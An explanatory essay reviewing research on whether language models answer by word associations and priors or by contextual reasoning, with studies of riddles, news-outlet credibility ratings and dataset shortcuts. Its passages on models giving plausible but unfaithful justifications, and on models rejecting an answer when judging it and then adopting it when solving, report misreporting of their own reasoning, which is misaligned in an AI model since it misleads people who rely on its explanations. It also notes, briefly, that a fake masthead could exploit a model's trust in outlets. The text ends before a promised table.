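# Surface patterns and contextual reasoning in language models, and what their explanations of their own answers are worth

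## What the claim says and what would test it

A large language model was told that a mechanic was waiting at a ramp to watch a compact tractor's drive belt under load. Given the choice of bringing the tractor or walking there without it, the model chose to walk.

The question is one of 500 about everyday choices that *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) put to four models. Each offers one option that works and one that sounds natural but fails for a reason given in the question. The best model got 18 wrong and the worst got 182.

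A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. One explanation of the tractor answer is that a model responds to familiar wording where a person would work out what the situation requires. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compares how models and people rate news outlets, and suggests that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors rather than contextual reasoning".

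A lexical association is a learned link between particular words and an answer, regardless of what the words mean in the sentence. Hu and colleagues took the tempting cues in their questions from a database of word associations. A statistical prior is the probability a model assigns to an answer before taking the details of the case into account. Contextual reasoning means reaching an answer from what the described situation implies, so that the answer changes when a relevant fact changes but not when an irrelevant one does.

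That last definition is about behaviour because the claim also comes in a form that is hard to test. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) hold that models "generate text based on learned associations rather than performing abductive inferences". An abductive inference goes from an observation to the explanation that best accounts for it. On their view, even written-out reasoning is a kind of imitation, because a model asked to think step by step produces the sort of text that tends to accompany correct solutions. This may be right, but almost any result can be made to fit it. If a correct answer is a good imitation of reasoning and a wrong answer a bad one, no answer could count against the theory. If the claim is instead about which facts an answer depends on, evidence could show it to be wrong.

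### What training rewards

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then computes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training makes small adjustments to the network to reduce the average loss over trillions of tokens. The finished model answers a question by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Floridi and colleagues borrow Murray Shanahan's example of a model that is asked who first walked on the Moon and produces "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation given the text it learned from.

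The penalty does not distinguish meaningful regularities from accidental ones. Suppose that in most text people walk to places nearby. A model that links words for nearness to walking will predict such passages well. Some errands need a vehicle, though, and a model that keeps track of the errand will predict those passages better. Both habits lower the penalty, but tracking the errand improves on the word link only in these exceptions, so the pressure to learn it is weaker. A link that holds in the training text but is not what makes an answer correct is called a spurious correlation.

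The same fact about training also supports the opposite view. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising this loss leads to models whose output is statistically indistinguishable from the training text. That text contains correct sums and coherent stories, and a model that could make no use of either would remain easy to tell apart from it. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" therefore does little to establish whether it relies on shortcuts, because training rewards shortcuts but also rewards any method that predicts better.

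Chat models also go through further training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of their models' training. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, which already included some instructions and worked reasoning. For the larger model, these two stages and a short one on long documents took about 47 days, and all later training took about nine.

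Those nine days were spent on three kinds of training. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the loss as still next-token prediction, but on a narrower sort of text. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers departs further from next-token prediction. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result against a rule, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A correct answer is rewarded even if it is improbable as text. Through all three, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 learn to write out a chain of thought, the steps before the final answer.

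This gives a model a stronger reason to work things out than plain prediction does. But a rule can check a sum or a computer program much more easily than advice about a tractor, and a check on the final answer rewards a lucky shortcut as well as sound reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, one of the first models of this type, was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable text.

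### Using a prior and weighing it badly

A trace of a prior is not always a failure to reason. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a belief, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the point. Before reading the details, a model finds the familiar answer 20 times as likely as its rival. The details then favour the rival by 5 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives

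20/1 × 1/5 = 4/1

so the familiar answer is still ahead, by 4 to 1. With natural logarithms the multiplication turns into a subtraction:

ln 20 − ln 5 = 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39 = ln 4

Given these numbers, the familiar answer is the best choice, even though it can be expected to be wrong one time in five. If the details instead favor the rival by 100 to 1, the sum becomes 3.00 − 4.61 = −1.61, and the rival is favored by 5 to 1. A model that gives those details only half their weight gets 3.00 − 2.30 = 0.70 and still favors the familiar answer by about 2 to 1. The prior is the same in both calculations, so the model's error is in the weight it gives the context.

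In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use Bayes' rule to argue that a model unsure of the answer will favour probable text. They add that a model need not compute a prior, or anything resembling one, to behave this way. Their analysis describes how the model's outputs relate to its inputs.

Researchers have measured the weights, with mixed results. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five models predicted numbers from examples that contradicted what the variable names suggested. As the number of contradicting examples grew, the names' share of the prediction fell towards zero, and in four of the five models the pattern was consistent with Bayes' rule. When the examples were not enough to determine the answer, relying on the names helped. The error was 17% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had relied on them most, and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had relied on them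 least. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested updated too little on new evidence, though larger models came closer to Bayes' rule.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found roughly the opposite fault, that the models they tested gave up their earlier preferences too readily. They showed each model a proposed answer, attributed to a user or a software tool, and measured how much of its earlier preference survived. Under Bayes' rule that preference keeps a weight of 1, but across nine models doing arithmetic it kept between 0.20 and 0.65. So "too much prior, too little context" cannot be a general law of how models answer, and anyone who claims it has to show it for a given kind of question.

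It also matters which prior causes the mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested a version of the idea that models favour whatever they have met most often. They used 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and add one fact ruling out a similar candidate, and scored fame by the page views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. Models made *fewer* mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting got 8.2% of those questions wrong, against 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from specific associations, such as between a person and an award or a field, and that raw fame does not explain them.

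### Three grades of evidence

**Right and wrong answers** show how reliable a model is on a type of question, but little about how it reaches its answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the opening 40% of 30 well-known riddles and asked for the rest. Two models reproduced 43% of them almost word for word, and a model that has memorized a riddle may also have memorized its solution.

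Wrong answers are ambiguous too, since the model may just lack a fact. Hu and colleagues checked for this by asking about the deciding facts separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low reasoning setting, 61% of mistakes came on questions where it got both facts right when asked separately. Ignorance is a poor explanation for those mistakes, but the score doesn't show what a better one would be.

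**Edits.** A minimal pair is two versions of a question that differ in one small change. One of the riddles gives December 31 as the end of the year and asks what the end of Christmas is; the answer is the letter S. If "what" is changed to "when", the answer is December 25. Across 30 such pairs, the nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones, which no longer contained the trick. A hundred adults scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones, so the edited questions are not harder in themselves. The drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98% to 35%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96% to 86%. All nine answered without an extended reasoning mode, so the figures may not apply to models that use one.

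Fascendini and colleagues also found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the edited version. This would be expected if models were relying more on a remembered answer than on the riddle's actual wording. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found much the same with 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Somewhat older models often repeated stock solutions that no longer fitted.

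If nearly everything that looks like a riddle has a trick in it, expecting a trick is statistically sound. Fascendini and colleagues consider this objection and reply that it changes the label but not the finding, since the models still did not check whether this question had a trick. That seems right given the odds calculation, in which the expectation is a reasonable starting point but a plain "when" should far outweigh it.

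Editing a fact can show whether an answer depends on it, but not fully why, because the edit also changes the words. A model might get the Christmas question right merely because it associates "when" with dates. A test should therefore use many pairs, in situations unlikely to be in the training text, and include edits that change the wording but not the facts, which should leave the answer unchanged.

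**Tracing the computation.** Researchers can read a network's internal states to find out what information it carries, and change them to test whether it uses that information. Kawada and Kellis did both. They found that a Llama model and a Gemma model both carried a signal for whether a proposed answer was valid, but only the Gemma model used it. Strengthening or weakening the signal changed the Gemma model's answers but barely affected the Llama model's.

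Intervention of this sort gives the best evidence about what drives an answer, because it tests the cause directly. But it requires access to the network, which outsiders have only for openly released models, and a finding in one model may not hold in another, as the Llama and Gemma results show. It also does not establish how often the traced process operates in ordinary use, which researchers can learn only by studying the model's behaviour.

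The tractor mistake is behavioural evidence. Hu and colleagues call their results "behavioral rather than mechanistic" because they could not see the computation or the frequencies in the training text. A model that chose by word association would make this mistake, but so might one that represented the scene inaccurately.

### A justification as argument and as report

Researchers can also try to get around these difficulties by asking a model why it answered as it did. They can then ask two questions about its justification, meaning the reasons it states for its own answer, and the two are easily confused: whether the justification is a good argument for the answer, and whether it is a true report of why the model gave that answer.

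A justification is *plausible* if it sounds convincing to a reader and *faithful* if it names what drove the answer. Another riddle from the same set describes something that speaks without a mouth, hears without ears and has no body. All nine models could complete its text nearly verbatim. Suppose a model answers "an echo" and explains that an echo has no mouth, ears or body, which is a reasonable argument. Fascendini and colleagues changed the riddle so that the speaker has all three. If the model still answers "an echo", the missing features did not produce its first answer, and its explanation was plausible but not faithful. If the model had written "this is a famous riddle and that is the answer people give", its explanation would have been a weak argument but quite possibly an accurate report of what drove the answer.

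A model's stated verdict on an answer can differ from what it does with that answer. Kawada and Kellis altered a model's answer by intervening on its internal states, and found that its stated verdict could change afterwards to match. They also found models that rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it and then adopted it when solving the problem, at rates of 93 to 100% on one family of logic problems. A reader who saw only the verdict would have been badly misled about which answer the model would give.

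People also give sincere but invented accounts of their own reasons, which psychologists call confabulation. The reason a model gives may well be the one that led to its answer, but a good argument is no evidence that the model has reported its real reason. This applies to the research too. Loru and colleagues infer how models judge partly from keywords that the models supplied as reasons, and they rightly call that evidence indirect.

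## How language models rated news outlets, and the reasons they gave

News outlets are a convenient test of judgement because professionals have already rated thousands of them by published rules. NewsGuard's journalists check, among other things, whether an outlet corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates outlets for credibility and political bias. Loru and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with those of six models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, two Llama models from Meta (3.1 405B and 4 Maverick), Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. All six models were released in 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

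The team began with 7,715 English-language outlets and tried to download each home page, keeping little besides the text. Many sites were dead or blocked the download. That left 2,286 outlets for which all six models gave a readable answer. NewsGuard rates 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, gives the full prompt. It asks for a rating of "reliable" or "unreliable" without defining either word, and tells the model to judge only on the page's contents.

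### Agreement with the professionals

The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it rejects, but agreed less often on the outlets it approves. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of the approved outlets unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. MBFC had also rated 916 of the outlets, and the models often matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the outlets MBFC rates medium unreliable. The models could only choose between reliable and unreliable, and neither is correct for a medium outlet, so that figure mostly measures how strict a model is.

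Loru and colleagues point out that some of the errors on reliable outlets may come from the task itself. NewsGuard gives credit for correction policies and disclosed ownership, and a front page may show neither.

The errors also had a political pattern. To compare outlets of different leanings, the team drew 40 at random from each combination of NewsGuard's political label and its rating, counted the mistakes, and repeated this 10,000 times. The models rated reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones, and tended to overrate the centre and the left. Loru and colleagues think the likely cause is that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, which leads models to underrate legitimate right-leaning journalism that shares some of the vocabulary. They do not interpret the pattern as a partisan preference.

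If that is right, the pattern is roughly what a rater following Bayes' rule would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence on an outlet's front page favours "reliable" by 3 to 1. If half of all outlets that write this way are reliable, the final odds are 3 to 1 and the outlet passes. If only one in five is, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the final odds are 3 to 4, and an outlet with an equally good page fails. An unreliable outlet in a mostly reliable group would pass for the same reason. Such a rater makes the fewest mistakes overall but is still unfair to an honest outlet in a mostly unreliable group. A comparison of error rates can't show whether the models distrusted right-leaning outlets *more* than the base rates justify.

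A smaller study, *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), found that the lean varies by country. It compared three models with experts and with surveys of the public on 47 American and German outlets. The models generally agreed closely with the experts, but less closely with the public. On American outlets, all three came closest to the views of centre-left respondents, but on German outlets they shared no such pattern. This difference is somewhat easier to explain by what people write about the American press than by a general political preference in the models.

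### Three lists of keywords

Loru and colleagues also asked the models to explain their ratings, because agreement with NewsGuard does not show how a model reached a rating. After each rating, the model listed "classification keywords" to justify it, "summary keywords" describing the page's topic, and "determinant keywords", the words on the page that had decided the rating. The team then counted how often each keyword appeared with each rating.

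The keywords justifying the ratings were mostly about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable outlets, and included "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias" for unreliable ones. Of the words that supposedly determined the rating, "local news" stood out for reliable outlets with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, while "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were common for unreliable ones. The summary keywords for the two kinds of outlet overlapped a good deal. Loru and colleagues infer that both kinds cover similar subjects and that the models respond more to how an outlet presents them.

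They also report that a few keywords were very frequent and most were rare, and take this as a sign that the models use a consistent set of markers. But, as they note, word frequencies follow this pattern in almost any large body of text, so it is weak evidence of how a model rates news.

A bigger difficulty is that the prompt asked for the rating before the keywords. When a model produced a keyword, the word "unreliable" was already in the text it was continuing, and "conspiracy" and "bias" are likely to follow that word whatever led to the rating. The keywords could not have influenced the rating, whereas a chain of thought written before an answer can influence that answer.

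The keywords may still be right. A model that had found a page sensational would list "sensationalism", and so would a careful human reader. But the model would probably give much the same list if something else had determined its rating. To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers need to know independently what influenced the answer, for instance by planting the cause themselves.

Loru and colleagues could have tested the determinant keywords in this way, but they did not edit any pages. If the name "Trump" pushes a model towards "unreliable", replacing it on the page with a less charged name should change some ratings.

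Their measure of a keyword's politics has a similar weakness. They score each keyword by the average leaning of the outlets it describes, but the models themselves assigned those leanings. The finding that right-leaning keywords cluster around unreliable outlets therefore shows that the models tended to label the same outlets "right" and "unreliable". It is not independent evidence that the words caused the ratings.

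### Ratings from the web address alone

In a more telling test, Loru and colleagues withheld the page and gave the models only the outlet's web address. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of the outlets a rater puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the outlets belonging there that the rater finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

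F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 90 outlets are unreliable, a rater who calls 100 unreliable and is right about 80 of them has a precision of 0.80 (80 of 100), a recall of 0.89 (80 of 90) and an F1 of 0.84. A useful F1 must be well above zero, because a rater who called all 2,286 outlets reliable would still score 0.68 at finding reliable ones.

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with only the outlet's web address and 0.86 with the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with only the address and 0.79 with the page. So these models could do most of the task without the page, using information they had already learned about the outlets.

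Loru and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether the models are assessing the content or recalling a reputation, and cautiously suggest that prior knowledge may be shaping the ratings. They are right to be cautious, because an experienced editor could rate Reuters from its name and would still notice if its front page filled up with miracle cures. Two totals can also be similar when the ratings of individual outlets differ, so comparing totals does not show how many ratings changed when the page was added.

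It is also unclear that relying on reputation would be a fault, since an outlet's record over many years is better evidence of its reliability than one day's headlines. Reputation is a sensible basis for rating outlets as long as the model knows the outlet and the outlet has not changed. In this experiment, though, relying on it would have violated the instructions, because the prompt told models to use only the page.

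Ratings based on an outlet's name should be least reliable for obscure outlets. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes an earlier audit by Yang and Menczer of nine models that rated outlets by name. The larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known outlets, and the smaller ones were more prone to mistakes. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only at about 0.50 with those of human experts, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Models trained on much the same text may well share errors about reputation.

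### Fifty people and a team of agents

The study's comparison with people bears most directly on its claim about contextual reasoning. Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers, with an average age of 28 and no training in judging credibility. Each participant dropped one of six criteria (factual accuracy, author accountability, ownership transparency, perspective diversity, language manipulation and writing professionalism) and ranked the other five by importance. They then browsed six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each, scored every site on their chosen criteria, and said whether it was reliable. The session lasted 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes a site.

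The team collected the models' ratings using agents, which are models set up to carry out a task in steps with tools such as a page downloader. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One ranked the criteria knowing only the site's address. Two more fetched the home page and up to two articles. Five others each scored a single criterion, and a final agent read their assessments and gave a verdict. The participants rated 37 sites between them, but the comparison covers only 27 because some sites blocked the agents.

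The agents and the participants nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently placed ownership transparency among their top three, while the participants seldom chose it and often ranked it last. The participants gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing than the agents did, and their rankings varied more from person to person.

The agents correctly identified every site that NewsGuard rates unreliable but often misjudged the reliable ones. The participants did no better than chance, approving reliable and unreliable sites about equally often. The agents rejected 77% of the sites the participants approved.

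The last figure is less striking alongside the other two. The agents rejected most sites of every kind, so they were bound to reject most of the sites participants liked and to agree with participants about most of the sites they disliked. Participants' approval also did not predict NewsGuard's rating, so disagreeing with them is weak evidence of a fault in the agents. The disagreement does show that agents and untrained people reach different verdicts.

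The rankings fit the paper's thesis even less well. Loru and colleagues observe that professional fact-checkers look into who is behind a site and that most other people don't. They also write that people often rely on surface cues, especially when short of time or attention. So in this experiment the people relied on style and tone, while the agents' stated priorities resembled those of professionals.

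Loru and colleagues also explain the two groups' shared first choice, factual accuracy, differently for each group. They say people's choice likely reflects deliberate reasoning about the content, but attribute the agents' choice to word associations learned in training. They may be right about both, but nothing they measured separates the two cases. The agents ranked the criteria before seeing any news, and a ranking of stated priorities doesn't show what decided the verdict.

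An early version of the preprint described a test in which agents running on Gemini and GPT had more freedom. They rated 71 outlets using criteria they chose themselves, and they could download pages and search the web. According to the agents' own accounts of their steps, Gemini searched the web for 23% of outlets and GPT for 20%. The prompt described search as a fallback, so these rates may not show how often the agents would search if left to themselves. The prompt also forbade any use of prior knowledge about the outlet, and part of the study's aim was to learn whether a model can obey that instruction.

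### How firmly the claim was put

In their July 2025 preprint, Loru and colleagues stated that lexical associations and statistical priors "replace contextual reasoning". In the published abstract, they write only that these "could influence evaluations in ways that differ from contextual reasoning". The results support little more than that. But in the published paper's conclusion, they return to the stronger claim that models work through associations, priors and structural cues "rather than genuine contextual interpretation".

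The version that reached the public was also the firm one. Sapienza University of Rome announced the study in *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, which presents the models' reliance on "lexical signals associated with reputation or ideology" as an established result. "Where a human judges, a model correlates," one of the researchers said more sharply in Scientific American.

The team calls the danger *epistemia*, "the illusion of knowledge that emerges when surface plausibility replaces verification". A reader gets a fluent, well-organised verdict on a news site and feels informed, although nobody has checked anything. This can happen, and it would matter even if the verdict were usually right. But the word covers two separate ideas, the effect on the reader and the way the model arrived at its answer. The experiment did not measure whether reading a model's verdict gave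 anyone an illusion of knowledge.

The group later generalized the idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where they describe epistemia as a product of how models are built and argue that it "does not depend on error rates". Under that definition, no experiment on the accuracy of ratings could be evidence against it.

### Changing the masthead and keeping the article

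In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested reputation against content directly by keeping news articles the same and changing only the outlet. They put different mastheads on screenshots of articles about dull subjects, such as a reservoir repair. They then asked vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

They measured the answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", so zero means undecided. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, the same articles averaged +6.32 under the name of *The New York Times* and −4.59 under the name of the *National Enquirer*. These averages correspond to odds of about 550 to 1 in favour of "Yes" and nearly 100 to 1 against it.

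They then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts and about the same length. One cited named people and public records. The other cited anonymous sources and used sensational language. Crossing these with four well-regarded and four poorly regarded outlets gave the following averages:

| | Well-sourced article | Article with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Well-regarded outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
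| Poorly regarded outlet | −1.00 | −4.21 |

In every combination of outlet and article, the outlet's name determined whether the article passed. Shoddy articles from respected outlets passed, while careful articles from tabloids failed. Changing the outlet changed the score about 1.8 times as much as changing the article did.

The model still took the article into account. Better sourcing added 3.29 to the score of a respected outlet and 3.21 to that of a tabloid, nearly the same amount. Under Bayes' rule, independent evidence also adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the prior. So the model combined reputation and evidence in a reasonable way, though it may have given reputation too much weight, which remains an open question.

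Liao and Cao call the result a reliability failure but accept that most of the prior is warranted. The model's ranking of the eight outlets was close to MBFC's, with a correlation of 0.88, though with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. The model was also asked about the *source*, and one article is weak evidence about a source. Its treatment of the *Daily Mail* is easier to fault, because it leaned towards trusting a paper that MBFC rates low. A forger could also exploit the prior by pasting a trusted masthead onto a screenshot.

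Two further results bear on whether the model *could* have judged by the article. When asked whether the article cited specific named sources, it answered almost entirely from the text and hardly used the masthead. Adding one sentence that told it to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's dominance by 89%. The same instruction may not work on other models. Liao and Cao cite work by Khan and colleagues on twelve text models, in which preferences for certain sources persisted despite explicit instructions to disregard them.

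The researchers also copied the model's internal state from a screenshot with one masthead into its processing of a screenshot with another. The rating began to follow the copied state at layer 19 of 28. Copying the state for a better- or worse-sourced article worked just as well at the same depth. Reputation and evidence seem to feed into one shared judgement, with reputation as the larger input. The researchers found no separate route by which the masthead affects the rating while bypassing the article.

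The masthead outweighed the article in five of seven models, and the outlet's bare web address did so in four. Neither an author's byline nor an appeal to authority within the text did so in any model. This helps separate the two parts of the original claim, since these models had a strong prior about particular outlets but authoritative-sounding words had little effect. All seven models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may weigh these cues differently.

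### Hiding the outlet's name

Eldifrawi and colleagues took the opposite approach and built a system that rates an outlet from its articles without receiving its name. A Llama 3.3 model labels each article for accuracy (with help from a Google search), propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. The system totals these labels, giving more weight to recent articles. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests with thresholds learned from outlets that MBFC has rated, then turns the totals into a rating of low, medium or high.

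The system matched MBFC on 92% of 60 outlets, even though Llama could not identify them from their articles. All the articles appeared after Llama 3.3's release, and half of the outlets did not exist before then. GPT-5.5, a far newer model answering from what it knew about the outlets, matched MBFC on about 56%. Guessing would give 33%.

The comparison favors the system, because it had learned from MBFC's ratings of other outlets and GPT-5.5 had no such examples. Still, the system reached 92% without seeing outlets' names, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only recall reputations. The tree relied most on the share of accurate articles, then on the share free of propaganda, and did not use a score for web design. Its errors came from outlets with few articles. It rated Fox News highly credible based on one neutral and accurate article, while MBFC gave the outlet a low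 rating. In the test the team examined, it misjudged no outlet with eight or more articles.

### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Loru and colleagues also suggest that models confuse linguistic form with reliability. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested a similar idea on four newer models, using only genuine articles. GPT-5.2 labeled 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no meaningful difference between the two kinds of story.

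Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten in the sober style of hard news, with their central claims intact. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10% of them fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. This suggests that the gossip's sensational style was not why the models called it fake.

Fifty stories is a small sample, and the ratings were unstable. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same prompt on the 249 entertainment stories it had wrongly called fake, its answer changed on 94 of them. Still, style does not look like the main cause of the errors. In 85 of the errors that Lai examined, the most common reason the models gave was that claims about someone's private life can't be verified, followed by distrust of entertainment journalism in general. These reasons are also self-reports, but the models had no search tool and saw only the article, so doubting an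 unverifiable claim about a celebrity's marriage was not unreasonable.

### Checking claims

A general prior is much less useful for checking a claim than for rating an outlet, because checking a claim requires particular facts rather than a judgement about a track record. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had sorted into six grades of truth. Standard models answering from memory had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the grades. Models trained to write out their reasoning did little better, and web search helped only moderately.

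When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the verdict. This makes the result poor evidence of skill at weighing facts, but it does show that models replaced the answer they would otherwise have given when the context contained a better one.

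A model's prior about outlets can also help it check claims by steering it towards good sources. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared model-written and human-written Community Notes, the short corrections that contributors add to posts on X. The model cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, and its sources had higher quality ratings on average. Those ratings apply to outlets, so they don't measure whether the cited page supported the correction.

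## How training ties answers to sentence form and word probability

The studies of news ratings could not trace the patterns in the models' answers to their source, because outsiders do not know what data those models were trained on. Researchers who know the training data, or write it themselves, can check whether it contained a shortcut and whether the model learned it.

### Datasets that gave their answers away

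Some of the earliest clear cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and should label the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large collection of these pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a premise, such as a photo caption, and had them write one hypothesis for each label.

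In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict labels from the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67% of the test pairs in SNLI and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar collection. Always picking the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The clues came from the writers' habits. Their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished data. For neutral sentences, the writers often added a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used "no", "nobody" and "never", or mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

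Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three of the best inference models of the time. The strongest got 93.4% right on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and 72.7% right on the pairs it had mislabeled. The clues had inflated the model's overall score, but it must also have used the premise to get most of the harder pairs right. Deleting the easy pairs would not have fixed the data, because if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels.

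Another shortcut uses both sentences but ignores their structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predicted entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training set, the rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of the pairs it applies to and the wrong one for 261, so a model that followed it would be right 89% of the time on those pairs. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

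McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote a test in which half the pairs fitted such rules and half broke them. They gave it to four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, an early language model from Google. All four nearly always got the fitting pairs right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object were swapped, although other research had found that it could tell the two apart. The researchers therefore attributed much of the failure to the training set. Adding pairs like those in the test to the training set made the errors less severe, which is good evidence that the original data had caused the models to rely on the rules.

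General-purpose models can acquire a related habit without labelled pairs. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna and colleagues (2023) asked LLMs whether one statement followed from another, and separately whether the conclusion was attested (roughly, a known fact). They then replaced the premises with random ones, so that the conclusions no longer followed. The models still answered "entailment" more often when they had judged the conclusion to be attested. This effect resembles that of the hypothesis-only clues but comes from the facts a model absorbs in pretraining, as *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out, so cleaning up a labelled dataset would not remove it.

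*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same sort of clues in three newer datasets whose hypotheses LLMs had written. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tries to fix the training instead, by giving less weight to pairs that a hypothesis-only model can already answer. Accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 percentage points higher with the method, but this is a poor measure of success because SNLI's test pairs also contain the clues, so using them raises a model's score.

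### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

When two features always occur together in training, a model cannot learn from the data which of them matters. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, describes an LLM that was trained to tell Spanish computer code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the texts by language.

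Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, investigate whether the grammatical form of a sentence can mislead a model in the same way. They study *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions about countries took this form, a model might learn to treat the form as a sign that the answer is a country.

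To find out, the team took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database of Wikipedia facts. They sorted the pairs into domains, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, and gave each domain its own sentence template. Facts about countries, for example, all read like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the domain by its meaning. They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, on about 21,600 such sentences.

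They tested the models with five versions of each prompt. Four kept the original template: the exact training wording, a version with synonyms, one with antonyms, and a scrambled one with random words of the right parts of speech. The fifth was a paraphrase with a different structure. They also tried each version with another domain's template, for instance asking about Paris and France in the form reserved for genres. The table shows how often the largest instruction-tuned model (13 billion parameters) gave the expected name. The team wrote the Paris questions to illustrate the five versions.

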